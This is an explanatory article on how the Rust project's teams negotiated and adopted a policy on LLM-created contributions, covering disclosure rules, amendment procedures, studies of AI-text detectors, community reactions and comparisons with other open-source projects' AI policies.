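The draft let a maintainer approve an AI review bot without checking whether a pull request's author wanted its comments. One contributor thought the reviewer and author should agree before anyone started a bot. kennytm answered in the Rust project's thread that a maintainer's approval would be recorded publicly in the contributor instructions, and that this record was the agreement. The contributor replied that maintainers could not consent on an author's behalf, and that imposing bots on unwilling people would drive them away.

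They also disagreed about who should deal with a bot's mistakes. The draft let reviewers require authors to respond to each of the bot's comments, even if only to say the bot was wrong. The contributor wanted whoever had started the bot to check its claims first. kennytm thought the draft already provided for this because reviewers had to indicate which comments they wanted addressed, so an author who rejected one would also be disagreeing with the reviewer.

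The adopted text drops the sentence about requiring responses and keeps the rule that a reviewer must endorse a comment before it can hold up a pull request. Every bot must have an account that individual users can block, though authors did not gain a veto. Blocking a bot mainly spares users from reading its comments, since anyone can still privately have an AI examine those users' code.

### "Authored", "created" or "generated"

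The April draft called LLM output "originally authored" by an LLM. xtqqczze objected in the Rust project's thread that only a person can be an author. Triplett was more worried by the draft's claim that no amount of editing can change authorship, and suggested limiting that claim to the policy's use of the phrase so that people would not have to accept a general theory of authorship.

In May TC supported xtqqczze and proposed replacing "authored" with "generated", the ordinary word for what generative AI does. He thought authorship brought unnecessary philosophy into the rules. Fon found the distinction pedantic and left it to Nelson, who changed "authored" to "created". But xtqqczze objected in jyn514's pull request that "created" still implied that an LLM's output could be a creative work.

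The final text keeps "originally created by an LLM" but defines the phrase as text that an LLM "generated", so the choice of word doesn't affect what people may submit. "Created" matches the policy's guiding sentence against using LLMs to create, but "generated" would have avoided the implication that xtqqczze disliked.

### How hard should it be to change the rules?

Both sides feared that they would be stuck with the first version. On 17 April Triplett proposed calling it an interim policy, hoping the label would appeal to both people who wanted stricter rules and those who wanted looser ones. Nelson refused because calling it interim would be a promise about the future, and Nelson would have been happy for the policy to last.

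Matsakis wanted a time limit, or at least a link to a process for gathering more information. In the thread, he proposed that a small, trusted group with differing views work on a better policy, alongside the poll he wanted. Fon replied sharply that Matsakis had more influence than a dozen other people and did not seem to understand what a compromise would require of him. Another member defended Matsakis's good faith but thought people would keep discussing the subject anyway, since nearly everyone wanted something different from the policy.

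Another member supported Matsakis because the project was bad at returning to things it had set aside. If the policy expired after a year, for example, the teams would have to examine whether it had reduced spam and made moderation easier. alice-i-cecile asked which rules would apply after it expired. The existing arrangement was unattractive because people could submit anything, but others might get angry with them. alice-i-cecile suggested that the fallback should ideally be something everyone disliked, so that everyone would have a reason to replace it.

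The member's draft procedure let the policy end after a year only if a project-wide policy had replaced it. Nelson objected that this left no room for a project-wide policy that still let teams set more specific rules. But Nelson welcomed the member's proposal to let the Leadership Council end the policy if there was evidence of active harm, and the adopted text includes that provision.

The same procedure would have let a simple majority of the teams' members amend the policy "without concerns". TC found this phrase ambiguous, because it could mean either that any concern blocked a change or that the majority could ignore concerns. Nelson confirmed the first reading, which meant that one person could still block a change everyone else supported.

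On 17 May Triplett proposed requiring a full final comment period for amendments because Rust does not normally decide things by vote, despite expecting that a simple majority would make it easier to tighten the rules. But TC wrote in jyn514's pull request that it would be extremely hard ever to relax the policy if any one of dozens of people could block the change. Another commenter warned that a deadlock is also a decision, because it leaves the existing rules in force.

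Nelson wanted the policy to be fairly easy to change, especially as the experiment was not meant to be permanent, and offered to use the lighter major change process. Huey accepted this but saw one advantage in requiring a majority, because it guaranteed that a variety of people had looked at the change. Neither Nelson nor Triplett wanted to give up the ability to raise blocking concerns.

The adopted procedure needs ten approvals, fewer than the 16 that would make a majority of the 30 people on the approval list. But it leaves TC's main problem unsolved, because concerns still block a change.

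TC also suggested a moratorium of perhaps six months or a year, so that nobody would propose changes before the experiment had produced results. Nelson was willing to accept this for the moderation rules if practical advice went into a separate guide that people could edit freely. The guide remained, but the adopted policy has no moratorium. Because a member can easily block a change, a moratorium would mainly have delayed amendments that had no serious opposition.

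### How the teams approved the text

oli-obk started the final comment period in May. On 13 May Matsakis objected to the procedure itself. He argued in jyn514's pull request that outsiders would treat rules for rust-lang/rust as the whole project's position, so the Leadership Council should decide. He had earlier withdrawn a proposal for the language team to work with Symposium, an AI-related initiative, after kobzol and others had made a similar argument against it.

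kobzol did not think the cases were comparable, because Symposium was openly in favour of AI while the policy avoided taking a side. kobzol also asked why Matsakis had waited a month to object. In kobzol's account, earlier policies had failed in the same way: somebody proposed rules for one repository, somebody else turned them into a question for the whole project, and nothing passed. Manishearth of the rustdoc team added that the Council's charter did not entitle it to take over a decision that belonged to the teams.

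Matsakis withdrew his objection. He still thought the process was unwise, but he accepted that the teams were entitled to set rules for the code they reviewed. He also regretted not finishing a survey of members he had planned with expert advice. His point about public perception was reasonable. Another member, Darksonn, wrote that a policy restricting the main use of LLMs in programming could look anti-AI even to someone who read it in good faith.

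Manishearth had also raised a concern that the policy might impede security work by keeping people from attaching AI-generated reports to issues. The revised text allowed clearly marked quotations from an LLM if the rest of the comment made sense without them, and Manishearth resolved the concern. petrochenkov of the compiler team approved the policy without feeling strongly about it, remarking that rust-lang/rust was not receiving many LLM contributions and that reviewers could also have handled them case by case.

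Fon's tally of 24 May originally showed two teams past the threshold and two short of it. At that point, jyn514's pull request showed these counts:

| Team | People on the list | Approvals needed | Approvals given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rustdoc | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Compiler | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Libs | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Fon later updated the same comment as the compiler team reached its threshold and the last rustdoc member approved. Libs still needed one more approval, and Triplett's concern about drafts remained open. Triplett began discussing that concern with Nelson, Huey and Amanieu, another libs member, along with a further one that Triplett had been unable to file because the thread was locked. On 10 June Nelson reported that they had found a way forward but would need until the following week to write it up.

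The rule on experimental pull requests suggests that the disclosure dispute ended in a compromise. Triplett accepted that disclosure would only be recommended for experiments, and in return it became mandatory once a change is no longer experimental. The circuit breaker was probably also added late, since it is absent from the April draft and nobody argued about it during the main disputes in May.

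The bootstrap team's approval is harder to trace. Nelson labelled the pull request for bootstrap on the first day, along with compiler, libs and rustdoc, but Fon's tally has a list for the types team and none for bootstrap. Bootstrap may have approved separately or through members it shared with other teams.

Pull request 1040 probably merged between mid-July and 5 August. The final text refers to the proposed LLM committee, which the Rust Project described on 14 July as still under discussion. In the same update, a project programme manager wrote that Rust had not yet moved towards a clearer policy on LLMs, although the remark was about the whole project. On 5 August Nelson wrote that the five teams had adopted the rules "recently", and the official discussion thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, confirmed the merge.

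## Can rules that depend on honest disclosure work?

The policy's conditions for LLM-created code take effect only if authors disclose that they used an LLM. The Rust Project acknowledges that it cannot enforce many of the clauses. Its stated aim is to "remove plausible deniability", not to catch every violation. Before August, contributors who didn't disclose their LLM use could say they hadn't known they were expected to. If contributors who have read the policy break it now, they do so knowingly.

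### What moderators gain from a duty to disclose

Nelson calls disclosure a "bright-line rule" that lets moderators identify a violation from what somebody did and consider intent only when deciding how to respond. For example, a contributor who posts an LLM's answer to a reviewer's question without disclosing it has broken the rule, whether or not they meant to waste the reviewer's time.

This settles the question of intent, but a contributor can still claim to have written everything by hand, and a moderator who doubts that claim needs evidence. The rule is therefore most useful when something else has already revealed that an LLM was used, such as an admission or a credit line that a coding tool left in a commit.

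The policy explains the reasoning behind this approach by linking to *Money laundering and AML compliance*, an essay by the finance writer Patrick McKenzie (AML stands for anti-money-laundering). American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The report is not evidence of a crime, and it causes an honest customer little trouble. But anyone who splits up a deposit to avoid the report commits a separate offence called structuring, even if they earned the money legally. The Rust policy similarly treats lying about LLM use as an offence in itself, even if the project would have accepted the code.

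The essay also gives reasons to be wary of such rules. Someone with $15,000 in legal cash may deposit $9,000 and then $6,000 because they wrongly believe that larger deposits are forbidden, and people who had never heard of structuring have faced serious legal consequences. McKenzie writes that most customers never notice the controls, while people at the margins of society run into them often. He finds the argument that the controls burden legitimate users far more than they hinder crime "very persuasive."

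The Rust policy avoids part of this problem because it penalises only deliberate misrepresentation. Somebody who accepts a one-line completion and forgets to mention it breaks a rule without lying. The pull request template makes this distinction harder to apply, since that person may tick "I did not use an LLM to create a change" in good faith.

The Rust Project has also had a version of the template without boxes, which only asks people who used an LLM to disclose it. It is unclear which version is newer. With boxes, a contributor who wants to hide LLM use must make a false statement or leave the question unanswered, and the Rust Project allows reviewers to close a pull request if its author deleted the question. Without boxes, a contributor who discloses nothing may have used no LLM, forgotten to mention one or concealed it.

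### Is undisclosed AI use like credit card fraud?

The policy tells reviewers not to "play detective" and quotes the maxim that the optimal amount of fraud is not zero. McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* explains the maxim with stolen credit cards. A shop could eliminate this fraud by refusing to trust anyone, but it would also lose most of its customers. Each check that stops some thieves also puts off some honest buyers, so beyond a certain point, adding checks loses the shop more in sales than it saves in fraud.

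Rust faces a similar trade-off. If reviewers demanded proof that each contributor had typed their own code, they would catch more concealed LLM use, but they would also spend more time investigating and drive away falsely accused contributors who might have become reviewers.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Shops eventually learn about most card fraud, because cardholders dispute the charges and the loss usually passes from the bank to the shop. So a shop can compare its losses with its sales and adjust its checks. The Rust project may never find out that an LLM wrote a change, so it cannot tell whether it is tolerating too much concealment or too little.

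The shop that chooses the checks also bears most of the losses. In Rust, the teams chose the rule, but when a contributor conceals LLM use, a reviewer can lose an evening to mentoring someone who is pasting the reviewer's answers into an LLM. If a soundness bug slips through, Rust's users bear the consequences. McKenzie recognises a similar problem with identity theft, where companies can take risks at other people's expense, and sees a role for regulation there.

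His account of profit margins offers Rust more practical guidance. A software company can tolerate a lot of fraud because another copy costs it almost nothing. A company that sells expensive hardware loses much more on each stolen order, so it may hold every first-time order until it has spoken to the buyer. By this reasoning, Rust should check most carefully where a mistake would do the most harm. The policy partly does this by warning newcomers to expect more scrutiny and keeping their LLM-created code out of soundness-critical areas. But a newcomer who hides their use of an LLM avoids the second restriction, leaving only ordinary review.

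### How well can people and software detect AI-written code?

In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), programmers trying to tell Python code by early versions of ChatGPT from human code were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They mistook 59% of ChatGPT's code for human work and 42% of the human code for ChatGPT's. Most said they judged by the code's style or logic. Reviewers have had more practice since then, but the models have also changed.

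Software does better, though not well enough to support an accusation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector from a small code model and two add-ons, one trained on files written by people and the other on files written by machines. The detector reads a file one token (a word or fragment of code) at a time and calculates how likely each add-on considers that token, given what came before:

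*score* = log *p*(token, machine-trained) − log *p*(token, human-trained)

If the machine-trained version gives a token a probability of 20% and the human-trained version gives it 10%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, which is weak evidence that a machine wrote the token. The detector combines many such scores to classify the file as human- or machine-written.

The best version of the new detector caught an average of 48.4% of the files containing AI-written code when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files. Six older statistical methods each caught less than 1%. The new detector did well on files a model had written from scratch but much worse on files where a model had filled gaps in human code, which is closer to how people use LLMs to change an existing compiler.

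With a 1% error rate, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-written code is. Suppose 20 files out of 1,000 contain some. The detector would flag about 10 of them and about 10 of the other 980, so half of its flags would be wrong. Pull requests often change several files, which raises the chance of a false flag. If errors were independent, an author who changed ten files by hand would have an almost 10% chance of having at least one flagged.

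Commercial detectors are better at recognising prose, which matters for Rust's ban on LLM-written comments and descriptions. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that an LLM had written from the body of the paper, and GPTZero missed about 15%.

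However, the detectors could not separate LLM-written abstracts from lightly edited ones. Depending on the period, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that authors had written themselves and an LLM had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. After Karr and colleagues ran the LLM-written and LLM-edited abstracts through a tool designed to evade detection, the detectors caught no more than about 4%. A Rust moderator who relied on such software would therefore catch people who had disclosed a machine translation or a trivial correction more often than people who were trying to hide their use of an LLM.

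Results also depend on which verdicts count as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed that both detectors rarely label older, human-written essays as "AI". But GPTZero's false positives rose tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

### Why the policy says that style is not evidence

The Rust Project warns that reviewers who judge by style are likeliest to suspect non-native speakers of English, neurodivergent writers and anyone who tends to over-explain. There is good evidence that non-native writers can be at risk. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share of texts wrongly flagged as AI-generated ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

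Park and colleagues also compared each text with a version corrected by a professional editor. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The writer and the content were the same, so the detectors were responding to style. A detector called Binoculars flagged almost none of these texts, but its low false positive rate is of little use because it also caught only 0.4% of AI-involved code files in tests by Xu and colleagues.

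None of these studies tested neurodivergent writers or compared people who explain a lot with people who explain little. The policy's warning about neurodivergent writers and people who explain a lot is plausible, since long, methodical explanations are a familiar sign of LLM text, but it is based on the project's own experience.

The rule that "style is not evidence" makes more sense as a limit on what reviewers may do with a suspicion than as a literal claim. Reviewers have no measured error rate, and a person they suspect has no good way to prove that they wrote something themselves. Taken literally, the rule goes too far, because Pangram's results show that style can reveal a good deal about where a text came from.

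The Rust Project does not apply this principle consistently. Its guide lets reviewers close a pull request that is "obviously" LLM-created but does not disclose it. One listed sign is a description that does not match the code, which is a good reason to reject a pull request whoever wrote it. Another is a description that states the exact tests the author ran, which a careful newcomer or an over-explainer might well include. The suggested closing message also states publicly that the pull request "appears to be LLM-generated", although the policy strongly favors private reports over public accusations.

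Publishing the signs makes them less useful, too. After Nelson's announcement mentioned the pointless `git diff --check`, a user in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* joked that reviewers would have to find another signal.

### What honest contributors risk

An author who discloses that an LLM created the code must meet the experiment's extra conditions, or a reviewer may close the pull request. If the author hides the LLM's use, the pull request joins the normal queue and is automatically assigned a reviewer.

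For someone who cares only about getting a change merged, honesty pays if

*p* × *L* > *D*

where *D* is the extra cost of disclosing, *L* is what the author loses if moderators discover the concealment, and *p* is the chance that they do. If disclosure takes four extra hours and discovery would waste eight hours of work, *p* has to exceed 50%. The detection studies suggest that the real chance is much lower for somebody who removes the obvious signs.

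Disclosure may also affect how reviewers judge the work. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less and were more likely to withhold approval if they remained unsure. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) found that GitHub commits explicitly crediting an AI tool drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though the tone stayed neutral. Extra questions mean more work for the author, but disclosure is meant to prompt them. One project quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) wants disclosure so that its maintainers know how much scrutiny to apply.

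The penalty for disclosing AI use may disappear where AI use is normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (interval −0.13 to 0.06), while labelling the author as junior lowered the ratings. Some participants may not have noticed the AI disclosure, which was in the commit message.

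Almost 98% of those engineers used AI to write code, so they are a poor model for Rust's reviewers, some of whom want nothing to do with it. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, summarised by Butler and colleagues, is more relevant. Engineers there rated authors who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. This is a strong argument for Rust's volunteer system, which sends disclosed AI code to reviewers who have agreed to read it. However, the system cannot help authors who find no volunteer.

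The mentoring channel is meant to help authors, but being sent there can feel like a demotion. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with more than 100 pull requests over a decade complained that somebody had moved their request for a review to #llm-mentoring. They wrote that they did not need mentoring and found the treatment "extremely patronizing". A respondent sympathised but asked them not to create code with LLMs while the project worked out its rules. An experienced contributor who gets this response has less reason to disclose next time.

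Projects that ask contributors to disclose AI use may get few disclosures. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of AI policies in popular open-source projects require disclosure. Debian only encourages it, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which request disclosure in their pull request templates. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 disclosed any AI use. Contributors to these projects may use AI less than other programmers, but the tools are now so common that many probably used them without saying so.

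### Penalties and protections

Lying about LLM use is the only violation for which the policy sets a penalty. An earlier version appears to have treated a lie as an instant violation of the code of conduct. In the adopted text, a lie still counts as a violation, but the first one brings a warning, and repeated ones may lead to a ban. Reviewers and moderators decide how to handle other violations. The Rust Project recommends telling the author exactly what to fix if the violation is minor, and closing the pull request or issue if it is major.

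Giving a warning first weakens the deterrent, since a contributor can lie once and lose little more than the pull request. But it also limits the harm when moderators misjudge someone, which matters when the evidence is so uncertain. The threat of a ban is most likely to deter people who hope to stay and become members. Someone who plans to submit one generated patch and leave has little to fear from a ban, though such people are also more likely to leave obvious signs that they used AI.

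Other parts of the policy make it less risky to be honest about using an LLM. It forbids harassing anyone for using one, even if they broke the rules. Reviewers who doubt an author's denial can report it privately, which spares them a confrontation like the one over issue 151868. Nelson writes that the moderators want to see cases that turn out to be innocent as well as violations.

The project has also addressed Nelson's fear that people might search the code's history for targets. The merge bot copies each merged pull request's description into that permanent history, but the project's template has instructions for contributors on marking their disclosure so that the bot leaves it out. Reviewers can still read the disclosure on the pull request page.

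The Rust Project also gives contributors examples of good and bad disclosures. One of the good examples comes from an author who wrote three commits by hand and removed an unused field as a result of an LLM review. The bad examples are the automatic credit lines that coding tools add. Specific disclosures help authors too, because reviewers can see how much of the thinking was the author's own.

### What has happened since August 2026?

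By early December, the Rust project did not appear to have published any results from the experiment, such as how many pull requests had received the `ai-assisted` label, how many of those had been merged or closed, or how many of the contributors had returned. Nor had it announced that the circuit breaker had tripped. Outsiders could count the labels on GitHub, but nobody seems to have published a count.

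The private Zulip channel for labelled pull requests was meant to show whether people were doing useful things with LLMs, whether they were learning, and whether they were coming back. A list of merged and closed pull requests could fairly easily show who came back. It is harder to tell whether somebody has learned anything, and the technical discussions that might show it take place outside the channel.

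The channel also shows only what authors disclose and what reviewers label. If few labelled pull requests arrive, contributors may have stopped generating code, started writing their own code after consulting an LLM, or stopped disclosing their LLM use. The first two would suggest that the policy is working and the third that it is failing, but the channel would look the same in all three cases.

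The circuit breaker also depends on disclosure, because the project can count only the LLM-created merges it knows about. If contributors disclosed half of their LLM-created changes, the recorded share could not exceed the breaker's 50% limit, even if LLMs had created every change merged in the six weeks. A pause would also delay only the people who disclose, which would give them a new reason to stop disclosing.

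In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a participant wrote that the project would survey maintainers and recent contributors about their views on LLMs. If the survey is anonymous and includes a question about undisclosed use, it could give the project its first estimate of how much LLM use goes unlabeled.

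## How did Rust users and outside commentators respond to the adopted policy?

When Nelson announced the policy, the Rust project asked people to comment in a new thread on its internals forum, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, rather than on the pull request or the blog post. The thread drew 12 replies, all posted by 9 August. Programmers discussed the rules at greater length elsewhere, and Linux news sites reported on them. Because the commenters were self-selected, their comments don't measure how widely Rust users shared their views.

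### Thanks for a workable compromise

multisn8, a Rust user who had only watched the negotiations, thanked Nelson for getting the policy through a long review and for staying open and transparent throughout. multisn8 called the text a "solid transient optimum" that balanced clarity, length and ease of change until the project could agree on rules for all its repositories. Fifteen people liked this comment and two liked the thread's harshest criticism, though opponents may simply have stayed away.

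Users of the Crystal programming language also discussed the policy on their forum, in a thread titled *Rust's LLM policy*. The original poster liked that contributors could use LLMs without making reviewers sort through generated text. Another participant, whose job requires some AI use, had often asked authors why they chose an approach and been told that the AI did it. This participant valued a clear boundary because maintainers would no longer have to argue on each pull request about whether it was the good kind of AI use. But such a boundary also treats careful AI users like careless ones, and the strongest objection in the official thread came from someone who felt treated that way.

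### Dictation and autocompletion for people with injured wrists

The user with repetitive strain injury said that completions save their wrists, because they usually know exactly what they want to write and can press Tab when the editor's suggestion is correct. They saw no room for slop in this. But completions can also supply knowledge the author lacks. The same user had typed a comment describing what they wanted, and the editor filled in an obscure video-conversion command that they could not have written themselves.

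Another participant in the internals thread said "smarter" completion might mean that an LLM ranks the editor's ordinary suggestions, chooses one method from a list of valid ones, writes a whole function, or modifies the entire project. The participant thought the policy would probably allow the first two, but said that a generated function depended on context and that project-wide edits sounded like a nightmare. This supports the policy's approach of judging the output and not the tool, since a blanket exemption for autocompletion would also cover whole functions.

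It does not justify requiring people to disclose every trivial completion. The respondent who called that requirement "probably overboard" was open to relaxing it. Clar Fon's project-wide proposal had already exempted trivial use, so a workable alternative existed.

Dictation is easier to separate from code generation. One participant would consider software to be transcribing if it used context only to avoid mishearing, or to choose between `foo_bar` and `FooBar`, which sound the same. If it replaced the variable a person named with one they probably meant, it would be interpreting their intent, and telling an LLM aloud to write a function would be ordinary code generation. The Rust Project could add this distinction to the policy, because people who dictate code currently have to rely on a forum reply.

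### The "presumption of inferiority"

The contributor with more than 100 pull requests had been part of the Rust community since before version 1.0. They sympathised with reviewers who were receiving poor work from "clueless" developers, and agreed that Rust should take a strong stance against it. But they objected that the policy creates a "presumption of inferiority" around anything made with an LLM instead of judging each contribution on its merits. They said they submitted only the best work they could produce without a reviewer's help, and that LLMs had made it better than before, but that people now felt entitled to put it in the "slop" queue. They wanted the project to change the policy urgently, arguing that AI-assisted programming was here to stay.

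Whoever moved the contributor's review request to #llm-mentoring was probably following normal procedure, since the Rust Project tells reviewers to point people there "liberally". But the channel both teaches newcomers and matches authors with reviewers, and even an expert may need a reviewer. A separate channel for finding reviewers, with a neutral name, would remove the insult without weakening any rule.

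The person who replied in the thread acknowledged that the situation "sucks" and said people who wanted nothing to do with LLMs had also had a bad year and were not celebrating the policy. The same person pointed out that the contributor had managed without LLMs for most of a decade, and asked them to stop writing code with LLMs until the project had decided whether and how to allow it "again".

That request was stricter than the policy, which already allows such code under five conditions. It could also make the experiment less useful. The project wants to know whether people do valuable things with LLMs, so it needs to observe experts who report better results. If experienced contributors stay away while newcomers keep contributing, the results will make LLM-created code look worse than it could be.

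### Can reviewers judge code on its merits?

A reviewer usually has to read a change to judge its merits, and reviewers have limited time. Suppose each review takes two hours. If 80% of changes are worth merging, reviewers spend 2.5 hours for each change they merge, including the time spent on rejected ones. If only 20% are worth merging, they spend ten. A reviewer with ten hours a week could therefore merge four changes a week in the first case and one in the second. Judging every change on its merits would be fair to contributors, but reviewers would not have time to do it if most submissions were poor.

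Reviewers therefore need a quick way to decide what to read. They could go by a contributor's record, as the contributor did in arguing from their own record rather than the merits of a particular change. A record of 100 good pull requests probably predicts the quality of the next one better than the fact that an LLM wrote the code. The teams gave up some accuracy in favor of equal treatment when they declined to set fully separate standards for members and newcomers. But past success is an imperfect guide to how carefully someone will check an agent's work.

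On the Crystal forum, the user magynhard argued that projects should judge a contribution by its value, not its origin. The user doubted that contributors need to understand every detail of their code, and proposed treating a pull request as a source of ideas. A project's own AI agents could pick out the good ideas, improve them and offer the maintainers a choice of solutions. Eventually the agents might merge small fixes themselves, if there were reliable tests and independent checks.

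This proposal addresses the review shortage because it would lower *t*, the human time each change takes. magynhard was also right that rules based on the limits of today's models may soon be out of date. But someone would have to build, pay for and supervise the agents, and magynhard accepted that volunteers could not do this overnight. Another participant replied that a small chance of a valuable contribution does not justify the work of checking the rest. They recalled Hacktoberfest, an annual event that encourages people to send pull requests to open-source projects. Many maintainers did not want these pull requests because sorting through low-effort changes left them worse off than receiving none.

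Even with a perfect code-checking agent, the maintainers would still have to decide what their language should become. Nelson calls the code "the smallest and in some ways least important part of the change". A Crystal contributor who quoted this passage had used LLMs to fix a few neglected issues without knowing the compiler deeply. The contributor came to see that many long-standing issues that looked like bugs were open because the community had not agreed on how the language should behave. The contributor thought it arrogant to believe that people still code better than LLMs, but did not think better code would settle those disagreements.

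### How a newcomer finds a reviewer

A commenter on a technology discussion site who admired the policy asked how newcomers who did not know any reviewers could arrange a review. Linux has a script that lists whom to email about each file, and the commenter asked for Rust's equivalent.

Other commenters gave conflicting answers. One said that compiler changes need an RFC and then a major change proposal. Another corrected this, noting that most newcomers' changes need neither. A third advised getting involved in the project first and not using an LLM to write the code. Somebody then linked to #llm-mentoring, the official answer, which satisfied the commenter who had asked.

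The Rust Project's guide explains this step, so the complaint that newcomers have no way in is too strong. But an interested reader of the announcement had missed it, as had several people who tried to help. Using the channel also doesn't guarantee a reviewer, since they may all decline, whereas a bot assigns a reviewer to newcomers who write their code by hand. The rule therefore pushes newcomers towards writing their own code, which suits the project's hope of turning them into experts.

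### Harassment and false accusations

Several commenters on the same site praised the rule against harassing people for using LLMs. One had received vicious insults on other forums and had not seen such a rule in any other LLM policy. Another admitted to withholding tested patches from open-source projects because they expected people to think less of them once they disclosed using an LLM.

One participant argued that the harassment and disclosure rules had to take effect together, because people will keep making accusations if they fear that any pull request might be hidden slop, and LLM users will keep hiding their use if they fear abuse. This is a good reason to protect people who break the rules as well as those who follow them, since an LLM user who is unsure whether their use is permitted may otherwise not disclose it.

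A reviewer can politely but falsely accuse an author of using an LLM without breaking the harassment rule. A critic of mandatory disclosure compared it to a police officer searching a car because the driver's speech sounds slurred. They worried that a reviewer could close a beginner's handwritten pull request because it looked AI-generated, and the beginner would never come back. Others replied that closing a pull request is not a ban and that reviewers who are unsure are supposed to consult the moderators privately. But the Rust Project also lets reviewers close "obvious" cases on their own. Its suggested message invites the author to submit other pull requests and links to #llm-mentoring, but doesn't explain how an author who used no LLM can contest the decision.

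Some opponents of AI think projects worry too much about such mistakes. In *It Breaks a Village*, fallible (2026) made this argument about Bevy, a game engine written in Rust, which had recently relaxed its AI rules slightly. They objected that the old rules had put the burden of proof on the accuser, as in a criminal trial, although rejecting a pull request is only a "mild social consequence". They compared rejecting one to saying "no thanks" to somebody handing out flyers.

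The comparison fits a stranger who submitted code generated in a few minutes better than it fits a beginner who spent weeks on a change, and reviewers cannot always tell the two apart.

### Critics who wanted looser or stricter rules

Some commenters on the discussion site thought Rust was resisting the inevitable. One said the era of writing code by hand was over and compared programmers who refuse AI to accountants who refuse spreadsheets. Another predicted that projects that didn't use AI to work faster would fall behind those that did. Others answered that a programming language does not need to change quickly, since each mistake in it affects a huge number of programs. The prediction also applies less to Rust than to a company racing its competitors, because writing code faster would lengthen Rust's review queue.

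One commenter made a deeper criticism, arguing that the policy restricts the wrong part of the work. It lets an LLM do the analysis and design, which the commenter considered the hard parts of programming, but requires a person to do the easy part, typing. Someone could abuse the freedom to study an LLM's solution by rewording an answer they barely understood.

Writing the code again forces the author to work through it but doesn't guarantee that they understand it. The better safeguard is the reviewer's questions, which the author must answer in their own words whether or not an LLM wrote the change.

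People who wanted stricter rules worried about what permitting AI contributions would lead to. A participant on the Crystal forum called Rust's policy a reasonable "minimum" and argued that nobody understands generated code as completely as code they wrote themselves. According to fallible, enthusiasts at Bevy began talking about even looser rules while the new ones were still under discussion. Opponents of AI then stopped trusting the limits, fallible said, because they assumed the next policy would be looser again.

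Rust's strict amendment rules protect it better against such a ratchet, but a committee for LLM policy could bypass those rules, so people who fear a ratchet have reason to care who sits on the committee.

### Headlines that made the policy sound like a ban

The headline of It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* suggests that Rust had shut AI out, and the article remarks that "they banned LLM use the way they did". But it also correctly explains that the policy allows generated code in a narrow experiment and does not apply to the wider Rust project. The headline of Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* could describe a project-wide position, but the article says that the policy is neither project-wide nor a complete ban. Linuxiac wrongly says that the teams adopted the policy two months after the proposal, when it took nearly four.

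Forum users made similar mistakes. The user who opened the Crystal forum thread wrote that the policy requires all nontrivial contributions to come from a person, which leaves out the experiment. Another wrote that Rust's developers had been receiving thousands of AI-generated bug reports and fixes. No published count supports this, and Nelson mentions only "dozens" of LLM pull requests.

Several people on the discussion site thought the policy was a ban until others quoted the five conditions to them. The confusion comes partly from the policy's wording, since its best-known sentence is an instruction not to use LLMs to create, and the conditions under which people may do so appear only in a later section. One critic who had read those conditions still considered them a very limited opening. That is fair for newcomers, who may not submit generated code for soundness-critical parts of the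 compiler at all.

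## How does the policy compare with those of other open-source projects?

Jane Lusby surveyed what other projects had decided about AI, and her survey provided much of the groundwork for Rust's policy. jyn514 took the pull request's list of precedents almost entirely from it. The list orders 15 projects and organisations by how friendly they are to AI. Five ban it completely: the phone operating system postmarketOS, the programming language Zig, the browser engine Servo, the emulator QEMU and the code-hosting software Forgejo. Eight others, including LLVM, the Linux kernel and Firefox, allow AI if a person supervises it and takes responsibility. The Linux Foundation, at the friendliest end, encourages its use.

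Such lists go out of date quickly. The pull request first put Forgejo among the projects that allow supervised AI and later moved it to the bans. RedMonk's *generative ai policy landscape in open source* (2026), a wider survey from February, gained more projects within days of publication. Since April, Zig has extended its ban, Linux has relaxed its disclosure rule and QEMU has begun to accept some generated code. By early December the main cases compared as follows, with Debian, a Linux distribution that voted on the subject in August:

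| Project | Generated code | Disclosure | Who is responsible | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rust-lang/rust | Under five conditions | Required | Author and reviewer | Five teams, by near-unanimous approval |
| Zig | Banned | Does not arise | Does not arise | Project leaders |
| QEMU | Small changes only | Required, by label | Submitter | Developers, on a mailing list |
| Linux kernel | Allowed | No longer required | Submitter | Maintainers |
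| Debian | Allowed | Encouraged | Contributor | All developers, by ballot |

### Zig's bet on contributors

In April, Zig's ban on LLMs covered issues, pull requests and comments, including machine-translated ones (Willison, 2026). By July, Zig's *Code of Conduct* also prohibited paraphrasing an LLM's output, using an LLM to correct spelling or find bugs, and sharing ideas brainstormed with one. It also prohibited talking about chatbots in the project's official spaces. Rust contributors may do most of these things, though they must disclose some of them.

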